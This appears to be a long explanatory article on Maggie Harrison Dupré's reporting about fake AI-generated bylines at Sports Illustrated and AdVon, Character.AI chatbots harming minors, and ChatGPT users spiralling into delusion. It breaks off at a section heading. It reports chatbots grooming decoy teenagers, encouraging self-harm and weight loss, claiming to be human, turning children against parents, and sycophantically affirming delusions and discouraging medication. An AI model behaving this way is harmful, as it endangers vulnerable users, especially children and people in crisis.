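# Maggie Harrison Dupré on AI company accountability for chatbot harms

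## Fake authors and a blamed contractor: the media investigations of 2023 and 2024

Maggie Harrison Dupré is a senior staff writer at Futurism, a science and technology news site owned by the media company Recurrent Ventures. In her staff biography, she describes her subject as the rise of AI as a cultural and business force, especially in the media industry. Much of her reporting is about who is responsible when an AI product deceives or harms people, and how the companies involved pass the blame along. Her first large investigation, published in November 2023 under the byline Maggie Harrison, was about product reviews that Sports Illustrated had run on its website under the names of people who did not exist. It won a 2024 Mirror Award, a Syracuse University prize for reporting on the media industry, and the Newhouse School's *Past Winners* page lists it under coverage of AI in journalism.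 In May 2024 she published an investigation of the contractor behind the reviews. Late that year she turned to Character.AI, a service for companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user.

### Reviewers nobody could find

The Associated Press has used software to help produce stories on company earnings since 2014, and each story ends with a note explaining the software's role. In 2023 several other publishers ran into trouble over AI-written articles. The technology site CNET posted 77 AI-written financial stories under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Bauder (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, that readers could learn about the software only by clicking on that byline. The Arena Group, which then published Sports Illustrated, was more open at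 another of its magazines, Men's Journal, where a note told readers that AI had helped produce certain health and fitness articles and that editors had checked them. Futurism still found the first health article full of errors, and the magazine issued a long correction.

The names that led to Sports Illustrated first surfaced at Reviewed, a shopping site belonging to the Gannett newspaper chain's USA Today. In October 2023, Reviewed's staff noticed articles on their own site by writers none of them had heard of. The Washington Post reported that they could find no professional trace of "Breanna Miller" or "Avery Williamson", and that the reviews of scuba masks and insulated tumblers opened with nearly the same sentence. Gannett took the pages down, put them back with a disclaimer that staff had not written them, then took them down again, according to Poynter (2023).

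A Gannett spokeswoman attributed the articles to "third-party freelancers hired by a marketing agency partner, not AI", according to Newsday's *Gannett denies that its marketing partner used artificial intelligence*. Gannett told the Post that the agency, AdVon Commerce, had assured it that the text was not AI-generated. AdVon's chief executive, Ben Faw, referred the Post's questions back to Gannett. As evidence that the writers were real, Gannett pointed to the LinkedIn page of one AdVon writer, who advertised experience in "polishing AI generative text" there.

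"Breanna Miller" had also reviewed products for newspapers in the McClatchy chain, with an identical biography. A McClatchy spokesperson told the Post that the chain required partners to use writers' real names and that it was looking into the matter.

Harrison Dupré's article, *Sports Illustrated Published Articles by Fake, AI-Generated Writers* (2023), came out a month later and starts with the byline of Drew Ortiz, who recommended sports and outdoor products on the magazine's website. According to his biography, he spent almost every weekend camping, hiking or visiting his parents' farm. Harrison Dupré found no social media account for him and no work published elsewhere. She found his picture for sale on a website of AI-generated portraits, labeled "neutral white young-adult male with short brown hair and blue eyes".

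Ortiz was already gone by then. During the summer his profile page began redirecting to one for "Sora Tanaka", a fitness enthusiast whose portrait was for sale on the same site, and a profile with no picture later replaced Tanaka's. Each time, the magazine moved the old reviews to the new name without adding an editor's note. The articles eventually carried a disclaimer that a third party had created them without the editorial staff, but it did not mention AI or that the author was fictitious. Harrison Dupré found the same arrangement at TheStreet, an Arena Group financial news site, where a supposed first-grade teacher gave personal finance advice in a five-step list with every step numbered "1".

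Two people who had worked on the Sports Illustrated content spoke to her anonymously. One described pages that ended with a photograph and a made-up life story. The other said that AI had also produced at least some of the articles, "no matter how much they say that it's not". The prose lent this some support, though people can write that badly too. One Ortiz review warned that volleyball is tricky to take up "without an actual ball to practice with".

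When she sent questions to the Arena Group, every author with an AI portrait disappeared from the Sports Illustrated site, without explanation. The company replied only after Futurism had published. It disputed that the articles were AI-generated and described them as product reviews licensed from AdVon. Arena said AdVon had assured it that humans wrote and edited all of them and that AdVon screened its content with AI-detection software. But AdVon had let writers use pen names "to protect author privacy", it said, so Arena was removing the reviews and had ended the partnership. Futurism and Bauder quoted Arena's response to the pen names as "don't condone", while Poynter printed "strongly condemn".

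Harrison Dupré added the statement to her article with a reply. She wrote that Arena's inquiry seemed to have consisted of asking AdVon whether it had used AI and believing the answer. She also objected that the statement never addressed her central finding, the non-existent writers with AI-generated faces. This objection is a little unfair to Arena, which did concede that the names were false. But a pen name hides a real writer who could come forward if necessary, and neither company produced a person behind Ortiz, who was presented with a face, a farm and a claim to expertise.

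### How the reviews made money

The follow-up, *Meet AdVon, the AI-Powered Content Monster Infecting the Media Industry* (2024), took months. Futurism interviewed current and former AdVon workers, obtained internal training videos and searched the web for more of the fake names.

The business depended on search traffic. Google favours sites with an established reputation, so when someone searches for "best ab roller", a buying guide on a famous magazine's site can rank where the same text on an unknown site would not. The reader trusts the magazine, follows a link to Amazon and buys something, and Amazon pays a commission on the sale. Many reputable review sites depend on income from these affiliate links, which funds their product testing. AdVon's workers told Futurism that they had tested nothing, and one said, "I didn't touch a single one." Google calls renting out a publication's standing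 in this way "site reputation abuse".

Money also came from the makers and sellers of the products. Harrison Dupré reported that Faw and AdVon's president, Eric Spurling, also ran a company called SellerRocket, which charged Amazon sellers a "curation fee" once an article featuring their product went live, and monthly fees after that. In a promotional video, a SellerRocket manager searched for ab rollers, opened a Sports Illustrated guide credited to "Damon Ward" (another of the fake writers), and explained that shoppers would take such a mention as validation by an independent publisher. A former worker recalled that AdVon's publishing system marked SellerRocket clients' products with a rocket icon and that those clients always had priority.

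The Verge investigated AdVon separately in 2024 and was more guarded about this link. *The chum king behind those AI articles* also described the ab-roller presentation and reported that the registered agent of a Utah company named Seller Rocket shared a name with an AdVon employee, but it left open who had chosen the products in the guides. Futurism's evidence of the link is stronger, since it includes a manager's public post thanking Faw and Spurling for the job and a training video in which links to SellerRocket reports appear inside AdVon's own system. AdVon did not answer Futurism's questions about the relationship, or about whether sellers should be able to pay for a place in a "review" without readers knowing.

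AdVon had income from both ends, and its remaining cost was the writing. It had paid a contractor in a developing country a few cents a word to write reviews. Then it built an AI writing tool called MEL and had the contractor correct MEL's drafts for less money and leave detailed notes on their faults. The contractor believed that AdVon used these notes to train the tool, and said that the company let its writers go once MEL "got trained enough to write on its own". A former employee also told The Verge that AdVon had turned writers into editors of machine text.

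One training video shows MEL producing an entire article. An AdVon manager types the headline "Best Bicycles for Kids", pastes in links to Amazon products, and writes nothing else. She clicks buttons for an introduction, product awards, pros and cons, and the software fills in each part. For one vacuum cleaner, it listed "lightweight and maneuverable" as an advantage and a tendency to be top-heavy and unwieldy as a drawback. The manager tells trainees to "just keep regenerating" if a passage makes no sense. The finished guide had the same structure as AdVon's articles at Sports Illustrated, from the introduction to the questions and answers at the end.

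Some of the published reviews confused one product with another. The Tacoma News Tribune ran two reviews of weightlifting belts that drifted into discussing trouser belts, and one of them recommended Gucci. More seriously, South Carolina's Rock Hill Herald ran five reviews of microwave ovens that switched midway to conventional ovens, and all five said aluminium foil was fine to use in the appliance.

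### AdVon's changing account

"AdVon's story evolved over time," Harrison Dupré said in an interview for NPR's *AI-generated articles are permeating major news publications*. The company changed its account several times, each time after Futurism had presented it with new findings. At first Spurling denied that AdVon used AI for any publisher. He wrote that AI belonged to a separate division serving retailers, and that the editorial side even ran software to detect it. After Futurism told AdVon about the video of MEL generating a whole guide, Spurling said that the company did use AI, "responsibly in combination with human writers and editors", for publishers who wanted it, but had never done so for Sports Illustrated.

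Evidence involving another customer casts doubt on AdVon's new account. A second training video shows a manager opening a Yoga Journal guide to yoga mats in AdVon's publishing system. The byline is Damon Ward, and a field marked "source" reads "AI". Yoga Journal's owner, Outside Inc, told Futurism that it had known of no AI use by AdVon. If that is right, AdVon did not always leave the choice to the publisher. The video dates from December 2022, but AdVon's lawyer maintained that the company had not used MEL for content until 2023. On LinkedIn, former workers said they had edited AI-written articles for AdVon as early as 2021.

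The lawyer then offered evidence of human authorship: screenshots of the edit histories of several Sports Illustrated articles in Google Docs, which records when text enters a document. A history that showed a draft growing over an hour or two would have counted for a good deal. The one for a volleyball review of about 2,200 words shows the whole text arriving between 5:04 and 5:09 in the morning. Futurism did the division:

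2,200 words ÷ 5 minutes = 440 words a minute

The article cites a world typing record of 300 words a minute. The times are rounded to the minute, so the real interval could have been just under six minutes, but that still gives about 367 words a minute. A guide to golf mats took two minutes.

So nobody typed those drafts into Google Docs. The lawyer then said that writers commonly compose in one program and paste the text into another. They do, and the histories are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with pasting from MEL. The calculation therefore shows that the screenshots don't prove a human wrote the reviews, but it doesn't prove that a machine did. The histories of the original drafts could have settled the matter, but AdVon did not reply when Futurism asked for them.

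AdVon has not conceded that AI wrote the text of the Sports Illustrated reviews, and the public evidence against it is indirect. It consists of the second anonymous source, the resemblance to MEL's output, the pasted drafts and the fact that a Sports Illustrated byline also appeared on a Yoga Journal guide marked "AI". Harrison Dupré called AdVon's version possible but added that, "looking at the evidence, it's hard to believe", which seems about right. AdVon did not dispute that the authors were fictitious or that AI had generated their portraits. Its lawyers demanded a retraction of the first article within seven days and threatened "protracted litigation" otherwise. The deadline passed, and AdVon had not sued when the second article appeared.

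Futurism disclosed in both articles that its owner, Recurrent Ventures, had worked with AdVon in 2022 to distribute some content on outside shopping platforms and still had a relationship with it for testing commerce content abroad, though AdVon's work had never appeared on Futurism or Recurrent's other sites. Faw answered Futurism's first questions by bringing up his personal and financial ties to Recurrent's leadership, which the article describes as an apparent attempt to hamper the reporting. According to Futurism, Recurrent's management did not interfere. *Futurism Named 2024 Mirror Award Winner for its Groundbreaking Reporting* (Hebert, 2024), a Recurrent press release, praised the exposé of AdVon but did not mention the business ties.

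### Answering for a byline

Harrison Dupré's case against the publishers rests on the fake bylines, whether a person or a machine wrote the articles. She argued in the first article that bylines give credit and "let readers hold writers accountable". A reader misled by an oven review can complain about a real reviewer or stop trusting that name. Readers could not do this with the invented Drew Ortiz, especially after the magazine reassigned his articles to Sora Tanaka. *Authenticity in the AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap*, by ethicists at Santa Clara University, draws the same distinction, treating the synthetic prose as the lesser problem and the invented authorship as Sports Illustrated's failure. Tom Rosenstiel, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Maryland, told Bauder that there was nothing wrong with experimenting with AI, but that hiding it was wrong because "a secret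 is a form of lying".

The other half of her argument is about trusting the supplier's word, and McClatchy is the most instructive case. It had a clear rule on bylines and knew by October 2023 that reporters could not trace some of AdVon's authors. Harrison Dupré told NPR that AdVon had also assured McClatchy that no AI was involved. After Futurism confronted it with the training video and detailed questions, McClatchy deleted hundreds of articles, published under at least 14 fake names, from more than 20 newspapers and moved to end the contract. Its own inquiry had not led it to take the articles down before then. Checking whether "Breanna Miller" existed required no expertise in AI, and the Post had tried to do so within days.

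After the Gannett episode, AdVon articles began to appear under the names of people close to Faw, apparently including his wife and his mother, in place of some of the fake names. Some carried a note that the publisher had updated them "to correct the author's byline". Futurism asked AdVon whether these people had written the pieces and got no answer. Gannett was still running AdVon material in May 2024, but by then it described the pages as "arbitrage marketing efforts", meaning that it bought search keywords and earned money from the clicks. Described that way, the pages were not journalism and did not carry the duties that go with a byline, but they remained on USA Today's site.

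The Arena Group fired its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn, two weeks after the first article. The company gave "operational efficiency and revenue" as its reasons and did not mention AI, as Morris (2023) noted in Fortune. A spokesperson for his interim successor said the firing was unrelated to the AI episode, according to The Deep Dive's *The Arena Group CEO Ousted Following Sports Illustrated AI Scandal*, and other senior executives had lost their jobs shortly before him. MediaPost's *Union Blasts Gannett's Closure Of 'Reviewed'* reported that Gannett closed Reviewed in 2024 and also denied any connection with its AI episode. No public evidence contradicts either company, though the timing is suspicious and the executives' departures could be read as a kind of accountability.

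In her AdVon article, Harrison Dupré cited a poll in which 80 percent of respondents said that what Sports Illustrated had done should be illegal, and 84 percent called it unethical. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,222 people on 13 December 2023, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI's *Poll* summary describes the practice as Sports Illustrated's "use of AI-generated articles and reporter profiles". This wording treats AI authorship of the articles as fact, although AdVon denies it, and combines it with the allegation about the profiles, which AdVon does not deny. The result is good evidence that people disliked the affair as AIPI describes it, but it does not show whether they would ban AI-written reviews, invented reviewers or only the two together.

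The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) grew out of a November 2022 notice that already listed reviews "by people who do not exist". When the FTC adopted the rule in August 2024, Harrison Dupré argued in *The US Government Just Banned Fake AI-Generated Reviews* that AdVon's fake authors, AI text and hidden paid placements would "fall squarely within" it. That may be too confident, because the rule covers consumer reviews and testimonials, and she did not discuss whether a magazine's buying guide is either. The rule also became fully effective only on 21 October 2024, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), after Sports Illustrated, McClatchy and the Los Angeles Times had all dropped AdVon. The Verge pointed instead to the FTC Act's older ban on deceptive business practices, which hidden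 payments would breach if any of the Sports Illustrated or Gannett reviews had featured paying clients.

The Arena Group lost the rights to Sports Illustrated in early 2024 and went further into AI. It renamed itself Paradium.AI in August 2026 and reported a third-quarter net loss of $3.6 million, against a profit of $6.9 million a year earlier, according to *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company blamed falling traffic from Google, which had made the buying guides worth running. Fake writers had meanwhile turned up elsewhere. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, September 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which buys established news sites and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. When the reporters began asking questions, the company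 started deleting articles in bulk.

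## Children on Character.AI: design, age checks and responsibility, 2024 to 2026

Users made the chatbots on Character.AI by giving each character a name, a picture and a description, and the company's own language model wrote everything the character said. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Users in the United States had to be at least 13. By early 2025 the company claimed more than 20 million monthly users. It would not say what share were minors but acknowledged that the share was substantial.

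In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intimate conversation with Character.AI characters. The company would not comment on the lawsuit, but it announced "community safety updates", including a pop-up that would direct users who wrote about suicide to a helpline. Futurism began testing the promised changes about a week later.

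### Characters anyone could find

The first article was Harrison Dupré's *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. She looked through public profiles and held a first round of 16 conversations with characters that promised support to people in distress. The helpline pop-up appeared three times. One character, whose profile advertised crisis intervention, objected when she asked it for a helpline. Character.AI ignored her questions, but the pop-up then began to appear in response to more phrases. Every profile she had found was still live when the article came out.

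In November, Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) described characters whose public profiles advertised a sexual interest in young people. When the reporters gave their age as 15 or 16, the characters flattered them, urged secrecy and turned the conversation sexual. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, who studies online child sex offenders at Purdue University, read the logs and called this "definitely grooming behavior". When the service's filter stopped a reply, the service invited the user to generate another. Character.AI said that it had removed the characters and that the user who created them had "grossly violated our policies". One character was still online, and it disappeared only after Futurism asked why.

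Later that month, Futurism found pro-anorexia characters by searching Character.AI for keywords. The reporters posed as a 16-year-old of healthy weight, and the characters encouraged her to lose weight. Another character, advertised as a comfort to people with eating disorders, told the reporters not to trust doctors. Character.AI removed some of the characters on Futurism's list and left others up. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating-disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, thought the conversations were dangerous for people already at risk, but cautioned that the effects of such chatbot content are not yet well studied.

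Futurism also used keyword searches to find dozens of characters about self-harm, all open to an account registered to a 14-year-old. One of them bonded with the supposed child over self-harm, and no warning or helpline appeared. Character.AI did not reply before publication, and the article does not mention any characters being removed.

The last investigation of the year was Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), which Harrison Dupré lists among her own stories. Some characters imitated murdered children, using their real names and photographs. Futurism again used a decoy account for a 14-year-old, and during the reporting the site's homepage began recommending more shooter chatbots to it. One user had made over 20 characters, nearly all based on young murderers, including five versions of the Sandy Hook killer. Futurism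 reported three of those five to the company, and the three disappeared, but the other two stayed up and their creator kept the account.

Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) reported a month later that the company had removed the shooter characters. Any removal did not last, because Futurism ran another keyword search in March 2026 and found characters based on many of the same killers, 24 of them on a single account.

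The company usually said that its staff moderated hundreds of thousands of new characters a day, using blocklists that they regularly expanded. Some bad characters will always get through at that scale, but reporters kept finding them with the site's own search box, often through words that a basic text filter could have caught. In March 2025 Harrison Dupré reported, in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations*, that the site hosted at least four imitations of Sewell Setzer, under variations of his name and visible to minors' accounts. The company deleted them after she sent the links. His name was at the centre of the best-known lawsuit against the company, so it was an obvious entry for a blocklist. After the company's collapse, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called its approach to safety "deeply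 reactive", and her reporting supports that description.

### What a decoy account can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults pretending to be children. In a larger test by two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters from accounts registered to children, and logged 669 harmful interactions. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, such as a character insisting that it was human or claiming to feel abandoned. They classed another 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, responded in September 2025 that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", in a statement to the Washington Post that Futurism reprinted.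 He added that the company was still responsible for making the platform safer.

Ruoti has a point about the total. The researchers counted every reply with harmful content as one interaction, so a single roleplay on a bad subject could contribute a great many. The arithmetic gives a striking rate:

50 hours × 60 ÷ 669 ≈ one every 4.5 minutes

But adults who were looking for harm held these conversations, and the rate says little about an ordinary teenager's evening on the site.

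If a company promises to protect 14-year-olds from certain material, one account registered to a 14-year-old is enough to show that the protection failed, even if the behaviour wasn't typical. The platform's recommendations are even stronger evidence, because the reporters hadn't gone looking for those characters. For Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* (2025), Harrison Dupré logged in with a minor's account and the homepage suggested a character called "Step sis", which made explicit sexual advances without prompting. Its profile showed 2.3 million interactions, which plainly didn't all come from reporters, though the counter doesn't record users' ages.

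Evidence of actual harm has to come from real children rather than decoys, and some exists. *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*, a Futurism report from December 2024, describes screenshots from a Texas boy who started using the app at 15. Characters declared their love for him and disparaged his parents, and one brought up self-harm, which his family says he then began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed a mother who had found threatening and explicit messages in her daughter's chats. The police told her they could do nothing because no real person had sent them. These conversations resemble those the decoys had, so it is unlikely that the testers had simply provoked the characters into behaving this way. But they come from families with a reason to complain, and they don't show how common such chats were.

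### The argument about design

*Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids* is Harrison Dupré's longest piece on the company, built around an interview with Garcia. Garcia said that over about ten months her son lost interest in basketball, his grades fell and he stayed in his room. She looked for a cause on social media and took him to several therapists, none of whom raised AI. His last words were to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones", and his journal later showed that he believed he was in love with the character.

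According to Futurism, the trouble began with how lifelike the characters were. They asked about the user's day, confided secrets and were available at any hour. Robbie Torney, who runs the AI programme at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that companion chatbots "are specifically designed to stimulate emotional bonds" and that adolescents are unusually open to such bonds. The characters were also sycophantic, agreeing with users when a friend or parent would disagree. (The next section covers how training produces this tendency.) Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, argued that a child comes to see such a character as an ally against a parent, who will sometimes disagree with the child.

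Users complained on Reddit that characters made unprompted romantic advances and persisted after a refusal. One wrote that this happened during "a literal mental breakdown". These posts don't show how often it happened, but they came from ordinary users, so Ruoti's objection to testers doesn't apply.

The last part of the argument is about money. Character.AI's terms let it train its model on users' conversations. Longer and more frequent chats gave it more training data, which improved the model, and a better model kept people chatting. Character.AI had no revenue when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in it in March 2023. Sarah Wang, a partner at the firm who sat on Character.AI's board, wrote that companies able to create such a "magical data feedback loop" would be among the biggest winners in AI. Garcia called training the model on children's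 intimate thoughts "terrifying".

Wang's post is good evidence that the company stood to gain from engagement, whatever the conversation was about, but not that anyone trained the model to flirt with teenagers. Showing that would require knowing which conversations the company fed back into the model and what it rewarded, which the reporting doesn't include. Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and behaviour at Oxford, made a criticism that applies whether or not the model was trained that way. He thought the basic mistake was to release an open-ended product whose makers did not know what the experience was supposed to be, since nobody can make a product safe when its purpose is undefined. Harrison Dupré repeatedly asked Character.AI how it had decided that the service was safe for minors, and never got an answer.

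### From a typed birth date to a selfie

For most of its life, Character.AI relied on the age that users gave. They entered their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. The app stores also gave the app different age ratings. Apple rated it 12-plus until about July 2024, then 17-plus. Google Play still listed it as suitable from age 13 in March 2025, although Google had threatened in 2023 to remove it over sexual content, according to The Information. Google Play also named it the best app "with AI" in 2023.

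Sewell's phone had parental controls, but at the time both app stores rated the app as suitable for teenagers. Garcia told Futurism that a parent who sees such a rating assumes that "somebody had to have gated this". No federal law required a safety test before release, and Google declined to tell Harrison Dupré what checks it had made.

After the lawsuits, the company promised a separate model for teenagers that would produce less sensitive or suggestive content, and added parental controls and notices of time spent. In January 2025 it barred minors from characters based on real people and from some based on popular fiction. A child could avoid all of these measures by entering an earlier birth year. The teenage version was also unreliable for children who gave their real age, since "Step sis" appeared two months later on an account that the company had recorded as a minor's.

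A much bigger change came on 29 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that under-18s would be limited to two hours of chat a day at first, then less, and would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company would also stop taking users' word for their age. According to PiunikaWeb, software first predicted a user's age from behaviour and moved suspected minors to the restricted version. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that the prediction drew on the type of character a person chose. Anyone who disputed the result could submit a selfie to an outside firm, Persona, and then an identity document if the selfie wasn't enough.

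There is little evidence on how well the age checks work. At the deadline, PiunikaWeb (2025) found that they were being rolled out only in the US, and gradually, while users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand noticed no change. Adults, including an 18-year-old paying subscriber, complained that the system had marked them as children. These complaints reveal only one type of error, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult has no reason to report it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a February 2026 audit of popular chatbots, identified no earlier study of how such products handle age in practice.

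Some of the teenagers went elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found smaller developers recruiting them from Reddit threads where they begged for alternatives. Jain had called the ban a "good first step", but she said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that it did not change the incentives behind the design, and that adults were susceptible too. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in 2025, more than two and a half years after its launch.

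### "Let users decide"

The founders placed responsibility for what the characters did on users. Shazeer said on a podcast in 2023 that the aim was to release something and "let users decide what they think it's good for". In the same interview, he acknowledged that some of those users were "lonely or troubled". Elsewhere he called the characters "just entertainment" and asked what standard anyone holds a comic book to. When Futurism found the grooming characters, the company likewise pointed to the user who had made them.

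This argument resembles the Arena Group's defence that its contractor, AdVon, had misled it about the fake reviewers, with users in the contractor's place. The resemblance is limited. AdVon was paid to supply finished text, whereas Character.AI's users, many of them children, wrote little more than a description. The company's model wrote the replies, which arguably puts Character.AI closer to AdVon's position than to Arena's. Its chatbots also differ from comic books because they reply to children who confide in them.

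In December 2024, a Google spokesperson defended the company by telling Futurism that "Google and Character AI are completely separate, unrelated companies" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing the startup's technology, or used it in Google products. Google also said it owned no stake in the startup. But it had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing since at least spring 2023 and advertised the arrangement. In August 2024, it paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the startup's technology and rehired both founders, along with about 30 of their staff.

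Google has a stronger claim to distance than Arena, which published AdVon's reviews under its own magazine's name, because Google never put its name on the characters. But it can less easily say it didn't know the risks. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google had refused to release Meena, an earlier chatbot by the same two men, because of safety concerns. In April 2024, four months before the licence deal, researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory published a paper warning that humanlike companions might endanger adolescents and lonely people, and named suicide as a possible outcome.

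Google could have known about the risk without controlling the product. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the Texas families, called Character.AI a "shell company" that Google had helped to create to test dangerous technology without scrutiny. The public record doesn't establish that, and the founders' frustration at Google's caution suggests they left for a simpler reason. Futurism itself called it "unclear" whether Google was directing the startup. Google's narrower statement that it did not design the characters may well be true, but its claim that the companies are "unrelated" is hard to accept after a $2.7 billion deal that brought the founders back to Google.

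Character.AI and its co-defendants moved to settle Garcia's case and others in early 2026, so no trial tested either account. In June, Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things* that Shazeer had left Google again, this time for OpenAI. Garcia had told her the year before that the two founders "should not have the right to keep building products for people".

### Chats for sale

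Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Lawsuits were part of the trouble, but the business was also still burning through large amounts of cash, according to court papers described by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

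Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its store of conversations. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reported that the draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling user data. Later in November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. The company therefore still held minors' records a year after the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, though the figure doesn't show that those children were still chatting.

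Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as opening bidder for the app and its user data, at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

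Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's 2 December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Both deals need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. State regulators were still resisting before the hearing.

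Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service and that chat histories will transfer so that users can keep their accounts. It also says the buyer will not receive any accounts belonging to users under 18, or any data from those accounts. That promise depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. If a 14-year-old entered an adult's birth date and the software never flagged the account, the company would treat it as an adult's and transfer its conversations to Smirks and Pangs.

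## ChatGPT, sycophancy and delusion: the reporting of 2025 and 2026

Character.AI sold companionship, whereas OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool. Several people in Futurism's next investigations had started using ChatGPT for help with a job or a hobby. In June 2025 the site published two articles about users who developed delusions, or fixed false beliefs, during heavy use. The press came to call such episodes "ChatGPT psychosis" and later "AI psychosis", though neither is a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies the term to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use, and leaves open whether the chatbot causes them.

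### What the families described

Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) relied mainly on unnamed relatives and friends of users. One woman's former husband called the chatbot "Mama" and said he was the messiah of a new AI religion. Another man became homeless and cut off everyone who tried to help him, while ChatGPT gave him conspiracy theories about spy groups. A therapist lost her job at a counselling centre during a breakdown, and a lawyer's practice collapsed.

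Some families supplied screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read secret CIA files with his mind, and steered him away from mental health support. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read the conversations and thought the chatbot's sycophancy was making the delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, a psychosis specialist at Columbia, also reviewed what ChatGPT had written and said nobody should feed a psychotic person's ideas this way. He was most alarmed by the thought of a chatbot telling a patient to stop medication. One woman said her sister, after years of stable treatment for schizophrenia, stopped taking hers when ChatGPT told her she didn't have the illness.

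The second article, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), included one man's own account. He was in his early 40s, had no history of mental illness and wanted help with administrative tasks in a stressful new job. Within ten days he believed the world was in danger and he had to save it. His wife called 911, and he agreed to go into hospital. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed details of the cases and some of the conversations, and agreed that they looked like delusional psychosis. He had seen similar patients in his practice.

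The headline slightly overstates what the article reports. The only person the article describes being jailed is a man with schizophrenia who had been talking to Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, rather than to ChatGPT. He had stopped taking his medication, and Copilot told him it loved him and affirmed his delusions. The police arrested him for a non-violent offence, and he spent a few weeks in jail before moving to a mental health facility.

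In one case from the second article, a man with no history of psychosis asked ChatGPT for help with a permaculture and construction project. He moved on to philosophical questions and came to believe that he had created a sentient AI, that they had "broken" mathematics and physics, and that he had to save the world. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and behaved so erratically that his employer let him go. Eventually his wife and a friend went out to buy petrol for the drive to hospital and came back to find his life in danger. An emergency crew took him to hospital, where he was committed to a psychiatric ward against his will, about 12 weeks after he first asked about the project.

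This is his wife's account, and Futurism doesn't quote the messages sent between the talk of gardening and the talk of a sentient AI, which would show who introduced the idea. Logs from other users suggest how such a conversation can develop. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it and declared it important. When one user wondered whether an AI that cannot feel stillness could be sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle" for research and philosophy.

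### Why a chatbot agrees

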